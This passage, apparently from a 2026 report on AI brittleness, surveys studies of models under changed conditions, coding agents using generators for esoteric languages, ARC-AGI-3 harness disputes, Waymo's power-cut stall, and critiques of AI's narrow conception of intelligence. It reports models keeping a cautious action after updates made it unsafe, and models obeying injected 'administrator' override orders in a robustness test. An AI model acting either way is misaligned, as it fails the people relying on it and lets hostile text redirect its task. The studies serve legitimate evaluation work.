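The two strongest models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, lost almost no accuracy to the first five changes. Earlier studies of similar problems had found large losses, including one in which a single extra clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. All four models did worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to an order to override the task, presented as coming from an administrator. It is debatable whether obeying such an order is brittleness, since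 a person might also obey it.

The seventh kind of change made the problem unanswerable, so the model should have declined or pointed out the fault. All four models did this at least 92% of the time when essential information was missing. But when the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models did so only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise usually worked through the arithmetic and gave a number. The smallest, phi4-mini, did so 47% of the time. Part of the failure may come from the test's instruction to return a final numerical answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same instruction didn't stop the models from noticing missing information. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, and altered versions of familiar problems are a milder test than completely new tasks.

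In Golsefid's first six families, a good model should give the same answer despite the change. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) instead tested whether models change their answer when the facts change. Suppose a program is writing heavily to a company's file server at the time of the nightly archiving job. The cautious choice is to log it and wait. Then a monitor reports that the program has scrambled more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, so waiting is now dangerous.

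Choi and Kwon gave twelve models 351 safety scenarios, each with and without an update that reversed which action was safe. When a model had answered correctly before the update, it stuck to the old action afterward 32.4% of the time on average. On everyday commonsense questions with similar reversals, the figure was 15.1%. The rate on safety scenarios ranged from 16% for Qwen3-32B to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, had a rate of 44%. High scores before the update did not predict which models would adapt. In scenarios about dividing a scarce resource, all twelve models scored above 90% before the update, but their rates of sticking to the old action ranged from 14% to 90%.

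When Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the result of the old action in cases where they had stuck to it, 85% of the predictions were correct. The explanations models gave for their choices usually ruled out a whole type of action, whatever the circumstances. This resembles a shortcut, because a rule like "never take the drastic step" works in most safety training but fails when the drastic step is the safe one.

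Another explanation is that the models distrusted the update. A message urging an AI system to abandon its usual caution could be an attempt to manipulate it. In a follow-up, seven models stuck to the old action 25.0% of the time on average. This rose to 44.4% when the instructions described the update as unverified, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 17% to 78%. Doubting an unverified report is often sensible, so some of the measured brittleness may be good judgment. But the average was still 22.5% when the instructions described the update as verified, which distrust doesn't easily explain. In a smaller set of 24 practical scenarios like the file server, where the updates came as sensor or monitor readings, the models mostly adapted.

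### Why training on chosen tasks leaves a gap

Training a language model with rewards for solving problems that have checkable answers creates its own shift between training and use, because users also make vague requests that have no answer key. The rewards depend only on how the model behaves on the training problems, so they can't favour the better of two behaviours that do equally well there but differ elsewhere. This stage of training is therefore underspecified too.

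In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case. They put the label A or B in front of multiple-choice questions and taught a small language model two ways of responding, each of which it used about half the time. One, named Alice, answers A questions and refuses B questions, and the other, named Bob, does the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

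In an idealised version of this training, each way of responding has a share w of the model's responses and earns an average reward r on the training tasks. If R is the average reward over all responses, training pushes the parameter behind each share up or down in proportion to

w × (r − R)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and on A questions Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. R is then 0.3, so the push is +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, and Alice's share keeps growing towards 1. Their performance on B questions doesn't affect the calculation.

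Regular retraining on recent tasks did not close the gap in another version of the experiment, where the labels were years. The researchers trained the model on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions. Accuracy improved on each year in turn but stayed at zero for 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours deliberately, mostly in a model with only a billion parameters, so they have shown that training can produce such a failure but not how often it does so in commercial systems.

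### People take shortcuts too

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by its colours but were smelling the paint, and a student who memorises a chapter and outscores a classmate who understood it. Animals and people take shortcuts too. The definition of brittleness allows for human failings by comparing a system's loss with a competent person's, so it doesn't hold AI to a standard that people don't meet.

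For that comparison to be fair, people and models should have the same information. Radiologists, for example, normally know a patient's history and do not work from a shrunken image alone. People and models also need comparable preparation, since a model that has practised on thousands of questions from the same source may have learned their writers' habits. And the test must not give credit for answers that someone could reach without doing the task.

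In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading a comparison can be when it ignores the last two conditions. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, still without X-rays, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Anyone comparing only the scores would have concluded that it read X-rays better than the radiologists did.

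They also found that leading models from late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six image and video tests when given only the questions. Random guessing explains some of this. A model that gets 60% of four-option questions right with the images would still get about 25% right by guessing. But models can also differ in how much they depend on the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), models with similar scores on medical image questions scored very differently once the images were removed, much as D'Amour's retinal models did on images from a new camera.

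Comparisons have found that people lose less accuracy than machines when conditions change, at least when the machines are older image classifiers. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but their answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Turning an object or adding a little noise to a picture could also make the networks of the time fail, while people still saw the same thing.

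The evidence on language models is thinner, because neither Golsefid nor Choi and Kwon measured how people cope with the same changes. People who checked a sample of 88 scenarios for Choi and Kwon judged the reversal valid in 94% of them. This suggests that most people would see why the right action had changed, but it doesn't show how many would have switched to it if they had been deciding themselves.

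## How brittle the strongest systems were in 2026

In March 2026, the leading language models failed almost completely on two new tests of unfamiliar tasks, one using obscure programming languages and the other using games without instructions. By the end of November, the best scores on both were at or near 100%. The improvement on the programming test did not require a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed nearly every problem at first, but the same model solved nearly all of them once it could write and run its own programs.

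### The same problems in stranger languages

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench has 80 short programming problems. The easiest are tasks like adding two whole numbers, and the hardest require well-known algorithms, such as one for finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counts as correct only if its output is exactly right on all six of a problem's test inputs. When five leading models answered in Python or JavaScript, the best solved all 80.

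The models then had to solve the same problems in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a grid of characters. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds every program out of functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. About 685,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are labeled "Python", compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Each of the five languages can express any computation that Python can, so every problem was still solvable.

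The models solved at most 6% of the problems in any language when they had its documentation but could not run their programs, and they solved none in Whitespace. Three worked examples raised scores by at most 0.8 percentage points on average. In another version of the test, the model saw what happened when its program ran and had up to five rounds to correct it. The best result in that version was 11%, for GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. Having a second model criticise the failed programs did not help.

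GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 often ran but gave the wrong output, because a pointer was one cell off or the program turned the wrong way on the grid. In the three rarer languages, 70–100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

Skill in Python clearly did not carry over, but it's less clear that this was brittleness. Sharma and Chopra did not test any people, and most programmers would also struggle to write Brainfuck by hand without running it.

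### What a shell and an interpreter changed

A follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested six coding agents on the same problems. A coding agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and feedback. Here the harness let the model edit files, use a shell and run its programs through an interpreter any number of times. Files carried over from one problem to the next. The agent had three submissions per problem and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each submission had passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

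| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, or 99.7%. No model had solved anything in Whitespace before, but it became the easiest language for nearly every agent. Its programs contain only invisible characters, which are easy to corrupt when editing directly but simple for a script to produce.

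The best agents took the same indirect route in Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and its commands can only move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, or repeat a loop. Anyone writing it by hand has to track the current cell through thousands of symbols, and a single miscount ruins everything after it. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, its 1,884-character handwritten program failed, so it wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. If the current cell is number 3 and the next step needs number 10, the Python code outputs seven "move right" symbols. The generated program, 24,500 characters long, passed all six tests, and Opus 4.6 reused the generator for later problems.

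Nobody had suggested this method to the agents. To find out how much it mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade generators and made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the shell, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses. When they allowed generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, GPT-5.4 still solved at least 77 problems, so its success did not depend on Python.

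Describing the method to weaker agents was not enough for them to use it. The researchers advised three of them to use a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and fix the generator rather than its output. With this advice, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same as before, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. The researchers then added a small library of working code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions. It had general routines for tasks like decimal arithmetic but no solutions to any of the problems. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7. Haiku 4.5 also stayed near the bottom however many times it could run the interpreter, because it could not use the results to write better programs.

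Both studies used the same GPT-5.4 model, so its training data can't explain its improvement, though the strongest models may have seen a good deal of Brainfuck in their undisclosed training data. The weaker agents weren't necessarily poor programmers in general, since all six agents scored within 7 points of one another on a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects.

### Games without instructions

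The second test came from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its 135 games, which are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games don't explain what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to win almost by accident, while later levels combine rules the player should have discovered by then. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. The foundation keeps 110 of them private.

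The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test, so the figure is not an average score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

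Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the AI system takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

A system that needs as many actions as the person gets full marks. One that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation ends the run. A system that beats the person gets a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last 5/15. If a system finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the person and then gets stuck, its score for the game is 6/15 × 0.25, or 10%.

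At launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, at 0.5%. Although the scoring is harsh, every finished level earns at least 4% of its marks, so a total below 1% means the model left at least three quarters of the test unfinished, with levels weighted by their marks. People could finish these games with no preparation, so the model's failure was brittleness in a strict sense.

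The best scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and includes both of GPT-6 Astra's scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

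Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November. Smaller and cheaper models mostly still scored below 10%. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it had reached 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test of grid puzzles with worked examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on those puzzles, at 84%, but reached 72% on the games. The list doesn't give the harness behind each score, which could account for some of the gap on the games. Still, anyone who saw only the puzzle scores would have thought the two models were about equally able to handle something new.

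### How the early models went wrong

The games record every move and the model's written reasoning, so researchers can see where a run failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a control did but did not work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 recorded that one key turned a container and another poured paint. It never combined these facts into the winning plan, which was to turn the container and then dip it to copy a pattern.

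The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, so it wasted its moves. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory worked as a shortcut on level 1 but failed on level 2, where the character had to push shapes into matching places. Opus 4.7 stuck to it and made no further progress.

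Players can compare a new game to a familiar one and still succeed. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. People compared the game to something familiar in 37 of 144 successful playthroughs, and language models did so in 26 of 119. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Super Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. The models, which had specially built harnesses, corrected 451 of 593 false conclusions about the rules in their successful runs. People corrected 11 of 15, a similar proportion. The researchers compared only successful runs, so these figures don't measure how often either group got stuck on a false idea and failed.

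### One model, two scores

The foundation did not originally allow special harnesses in its official scores, for good reasons that *ARC-AGI-3* sets out. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another, so the harness seemed to be tailored to particular games. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. The official set-up gave every model the same short instructions and no tools.

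OpenAI objected that this set-up made its models forget. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it answers, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes in its replies, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part as well. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

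Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of it, but considered general settings fair if any customer could use them and the tester reported them clearly. The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra with both the Standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, and the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its private reasoning and summarised long histories.

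ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at $18,817. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. In one adapter run, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. But the best run cost about $340 a game, far more than the foundation paid its human testers, who received about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they finished.

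Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the model itself had improved a great deal, and the adapter accounts for the remaining 37 points.

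The adapter seems the fairer way to compare Astra with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves and the adapter supplied no information about the games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. It also tests a useful skill, since a model that wrote down everything it needed would lose little when its private reasoning disappeared. Both scores depend on the setup as well as the model, so a company deciding whether to rely on Astra needs to know how it performs with the memory and tools it will have.

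### Whether the games were still unfamiliar

By the summer, AI companies knew what kind of test to prepare for and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, either accidentally or deliberately. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the puzzles' numbers stand for, although its instructions did not include them.

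The ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules, so that memorising the public games would help little. Practice with the general format might still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in these games, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with conventional rules, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In one that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of the foundation replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

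Neither side could settle the question without knowing what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on. The evidence is consistent with a mixture of better reasoning and greater familiarity with the format. The same doubt applies to the autumn's near-perfect scores, which show that the best systems can learn new games of this type but are weaker evidence about tasks nobody had prepared for.

### Why adaptation worked

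In both tests, mistakes were quick and easy to detect. An interpreter runs a short program almost at once and gives the same output every time. In the games, every action has a visible result and nothing changes while the player is thinking. A system can therefore try an idea, see that it is wrong and try another without human help.

Feedback alone wasn't enough. With five rounds of it, GPT-5.4 reached only 11% in the first EsoLang study, and unlimited runs did little for Haiku 4.5. The successful systems also restated the new task in terms they could already handle. The coding agents turned Brainfuck into a Python problem. In its notes on the games, Astra translated coloured shapes into a compact code of its own, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. In a separate trial where it could also run programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added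 code to handle guards and patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an outside harness called Tycho that uses a similar method. It can have a model build a working simulation of the game and try to prove the simulation wrong before using it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July.

The brittleness was sometimes in the model and sometimes in the system around it. GPT-5.4 had the ability to solve the Brainfuck problems but needed tools to do it. Haiku 4.5 failed with the same tools, even after the researchers gave it working code. Tools make up for a model's unfamiliarity with a task only if the model can build something useful with them.

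This kind of adaptation also depends on the task. Brainfuck's complete rules fit on a page, so a Python program can reproduce them exactly. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could automate any field in which they had enough background knowledge and received exact feedback on whether they were right, but much ordinary work does not provide that feedback.

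### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Astra improved at the games, but its results on other work were mixed. According to TNW, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as its predecessor on a broad index of tests. Astra did better on long office tasks but worse on some other kinds of work, including banking support and reasoning about long documents.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the AI research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. No program could mark the answers, so it graded them by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. None of the models reached that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games the same month, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% and Fable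 5.2 about 98%, so those scores gave no basis for predicting that Fable 5.2 would lead by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks.

These results don't measure brittleness directly, because Epoch AI did not compare each task with a more familiar version of it, and some of the work may just have been hard. Epoch AI's employees also know the organisation's earlier research and its readers, which a model has to pick up from its instructions. But the models' failures are still informative. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. When there is no interpreter or game to expose mistakes, a system has to judge whether its own work is good enough, and it will stop too early if it overrates that work.

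### Driverless cars in a power cut

A deployed system may also have no safe way to experiment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's account of the incident, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it ran fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

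Such an arrangement can fail suddenly. In an invented example, staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits for long. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 40 every minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour, even though each car is doing exactly what it did before. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because the failure depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

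A competent driver would have crossed each junction without asking for help, so the service was brittle even though the cars' driving software could usually cope. Waymo updated the whole fleet so that cars would receive information about power cuts and could proceed more decisively, and it revised its emergency procedures. Unlike the coding agents, which changed their method after a failed attempt, the cars relied on engineers to change theirs. The update deals with dark traffic lights, but another event could still cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

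## The argument that AI rests on a narrow way of knowing

Tests of brittleness measure how well a system reaches a goal set for it, such as a correct program or a finished game. Critics who call AI epistemologically narrow doubt that intelligence consists only of reaching such goals. *Abundant intelligences* makes their case most fully. In it, Jason Edward Lewis and colleagues write that AI has an "epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem, meaning that biased and harmful systems result from a mistake about what knowledge is. Lewis, who is Hawaiian and Samoan, teaches computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. His co-author Hēmi Whaanga is a linguist at Massey University's School of Māori Knowledge in New Zealand.

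They don't number the steps of their argument, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers build assumptions into computer systems. They assume that the user is an individual who puts personal well-being first, that culture is secondary, that text and context are separable, and that only instrumental reason, which works out the means to a given end, yields useful knowledge.
2. Standard definitions make intelligence a property of a single agent pursuing goals.
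3. Other ways of knowing exist. Communities have tested them over long periods and have their own means of checking knowledge and passing it on.
4. Leaving these out makes AI systems incompetent in the varied settings in which people live.

Conclusion: the present foundation of AI is inadequate, and researchers need a wider one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about incompetence. If leaving out other ways of knowing did no damage, relying on only one would not be a flaw in AI.

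### Earlier critics of AI and of science

Parts of this argument are decades old. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among the knowledge engineers who built expert systems. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence*, she reported that they systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it. She connected this habit with how selectively they collected knowledge from specialists.

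Suppose an engineer interviews a physician about diagnosing pneumonia. The physician lists symptoms and tests, and the engineer turns them into rules. The physician also always asks the night nurse whether the patient looks worse, but neither of them thinks of this as part of diagnosis, so neither mentions it and the program has no rule about it. The engineers Forsythe studied said that such programs "fall off the knowledge cliff", much as Lenat and Feigenbaum had described. They thought the problem was purely technical, while Forsythe also blamed their tacit assumptions.

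In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), the computer scientist Alison Adam asked whose knowledge these programs contained. One of the projects she examined was Cyc, which a small group of professionals built by writing down what they themselves took for granted. Adam argued that calling the result common sense concealed whose assumptions it contained, and that written statements leave out what people know through their bodies and skills. Lewis and colleagues credit her critique with starting the movement for feminist AI.

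Adam was applying ideas from feminist studies of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway (1988) called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She argued that all vision depends on a particular eye or instrument. A dog has few cells for colour but a large part of its brain for smells, and a satellite camera picks up things that neither dogs nor people can see. Each has a real but partial view of the world. Haraway called knowledge "situated" when its holder admits to seeing from a particular position and can answer for what that view leaves out. On her account, objectivity comes from joining partial views and criticising them.

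The philosopher Sandra Harding turned this into a proposed method, which she called "strong objectivity". Scientists catch one another's biases when those biases differ, but they can't easily catch an assumption that the whole profession shares. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Harding therefore argued that research should start from the lives of people outside the profession. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, standpoint theorists have often started from women's experience of caring work. For example, a team of young engineers designing a pill-reminder app might all assume that patients manage their own medicines, so nobody would question it. A woman who sorts her father's pills every Sunday would notice the mistake.

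Philip Agre explained why such mistakes are hard to notice. As a graduate student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s, he came to doubt the theory that people act by making plans and carrying them out. In technical papers, "plan" meant a particular data structure, rather like a computer program, but in conversation researchers used the word for any orderly behaviour. So when Agre said that people do not get through the day by planning, his colleagues took him to mean that behaviour has no order, which sounded absurd.

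Agre (1997) recalls spending a couple of years writing down small domestic events, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit during the washing-up. He concluded that AI should start from routine dealings with familiar surroundings instead of problem-solving in the head. His fellow student David Chapman then wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment. But Pengi still had an overhead view of its world, as older programs did, and Agre gave up hope of breaking completely with earlier AI. He recommended a "critical technical practice", in which engineers keep building systems but treat persistent failures as possible signs that an underlying idea is wrong. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, considers this habit of reflection a more lasting contribution than Agre's attempt at a different kind of AI.

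### Whether models inherit their designers' assumptions

The engineers Forsythe studied wrote every rule, so whatever they overlooked was missing from the program. A language model learns from an enormous amount of other people's writing, including novels, prayers, letters and family quarrels. It can pick up how people write about trust without anyone having to decide that trust matters. If someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in a distant city, the reply may well mention an ageing parent, even though no designer wrote a rule about parents.

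This is a serious objection to the premise about built-in assumptions, and Lewis and colleagues do little to answer it. They list the assumptions but don't document them in particular systems. They support the premise with a quotation from a 2000 paper, which says computers are less flexible and nuanced than human activity. Their wording of the premise fits the software of that time better than it fits a chatbot.

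The best reply is that designers make choices that the training text cannot undo. They decide which answers to reward, and might, for example, grade answers about soil only against laboratory results. They also design the product, and a typical chatbot is built for one user in a private conversation. Three sisters deciding together where their mother should live would each get separate advice, based on her own description of the problem, unless they used the chatbot together.

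Daniel Roy raised a different objection to Forsythe's argument. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay from an MIT course, he argues that knowledge engineers failed to express their idea of knowledge largely because the available ways of representing it were so restrictive. On this account, the engineers need not have held narrow beliefs. That may be fair to them, but it still leaves their tools narrow. Roy also accepts that any scheme for representing knowledge commits its users to some view of what exists and how to reason about it.

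A modest version of the premise therefore holds. Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023) state it as a principle in *Relation-Oriented AI*: "All technical systems are cultural and social systems." Designers' choices limit what a system does, whether or not the designers notice them. The longer list, which includes the selfish user and secondary culture, is a separate factual claim about each system it is applied to, and it may be false of a given chatbot.

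### A definition with one agent in it

Lewis and colleagues examine most closely a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter arrived at this definition by collecting ten others, mostly from psychologists, and extracting what they had in common.

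Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and look for it in what an agent achieves in its surroundings. Lewis and colleagues like this part of the account, which is close to the view that intelligence arises between an agent and its world. But they object that Legg and Hutter treat the agent as self-contained and intelligence as something it possesses, whereas they think every agent arrives in a web of relations that already exists. Their reading of the text is correct, since Legg and Hutter say outright that their ten definitions, and practically all others, treat intelligence as a property of an individual.

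Lewis has also incorrectly described this agent as selfish. In *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article from Canada's social science research council, he imagines that his team's own cultures would find a person who behaved like a rational, goal-seeking, self-serving agent "selfish, foolish, not a good community member, and not intelligent". But Legg and Hutter leave the goal open. An agent whose goal is to feed the neighbours' children counts as more intelligent the better it feeds them.

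The two sides still disagree about whether intelligence includes judging goals. Legg and Hutter's definition provides no way to judge them, so an agent can score highly while pursuing something pointless or cruel. In the communities Lewis has in mind, knowing what is worth doing is part of being intelligent. Neither side has made a factual error, because they use the word for different things, but the wider use makes intelligence much harder to quantify.

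Legg and Hutter did consider culture. One definition they discuss, by the psychologist Anne Anastasi, describes intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. They reply that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. This is rather like what happened to Agre with "planning". In ordinary speech, "environment" is broad enough to take in any objection about culture, but in the mathematics it means something much more specific. The formal measure of an agent π is

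Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose that a solitary puzzle takes 100 bits to describe and a version with a second player takes 120. The solitary version gets 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight. A village, with its history, quarrels and customs, would need a vastly longer program. The sum includes the village, as Legg and Hutter promised, but gives it a weight so close to zero that an agent could fail there completely and its score would barely drop. Lewis and colleagues don't discuss the formula, though it supports their complaint better than the verbal definition does.

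Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification for reasons unrelated to Indigenous thought. A defender could answer that an agent able to learn in every simple environment would need a general ability that should carry over to villages. That may be true, but the measure does not test this prediction about agents. The weights also depend on the programming language. Villages would count for more in a language with a short built-in command for village life. Even a measure called universal therefore depends on a particular choice of language, as Haraway would have expected.

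The premise about definitions is therefore true of the best-known definition. But it is doubtful how much this affects real systems. No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can train a model on the full formula, and Lewis and colleagues themselves remark that most AI researchers don't worry much about defining intelligence.

### What the history of a definition can show

Lewis and colleagues also make a harsher charge, that Legg and Hutter's conception relies heavily on a definition by Linda Gottfredson, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 as part of a statement on mainstream research. The statement also asserted that the average IQ scores of racial groups differ. Gottfredson had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not respond. Lewis and colleagues report that only ten of the signatories were experts in measuring intelligence, and that twenty,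 including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund. They describe the fund as the main source of funding for studies aimed at proving Black people genetically inferior.

The obvious objection is that a definition with an ugly history can still be correct. Part of the history here also belongs to Gottfredson's definition rather than Legg and Hutter's. They built theirs from the ten others and brought in Gottfredson's only afterwards, for comparison, when they said that the two did not conflict. One of the ten, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving what you want from life within your "sociocultural context". Legg and Hutter also warned that cultures value different mental abilities, and that a truly objective comparison of scores between cultures might be impossible.

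History can still matter when it bears on the evidence. Legg and Hutter cite Gottfredson's statement in their introduction to show that experts broadly agree about what intelligence is, and later call her definition mainstream because 52 experts signed it. If only 40% of the people she approached signed, and few of the signers were specialists, the statement is poor evidence of agreement. That would weaken a supporting claim in Legg and Hutter's paper, but it wouldn't affect the definition itself.

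Lewis and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Stephen Cave, who traced how Europeans used supposed differences in intelligence to justify colonial rule and how eugenicists used tests to decide who should have children. This history is a good reason to be cautious about how people use any single number to rank minds, whether or not the number is accurate.

### Rival traditions under one label

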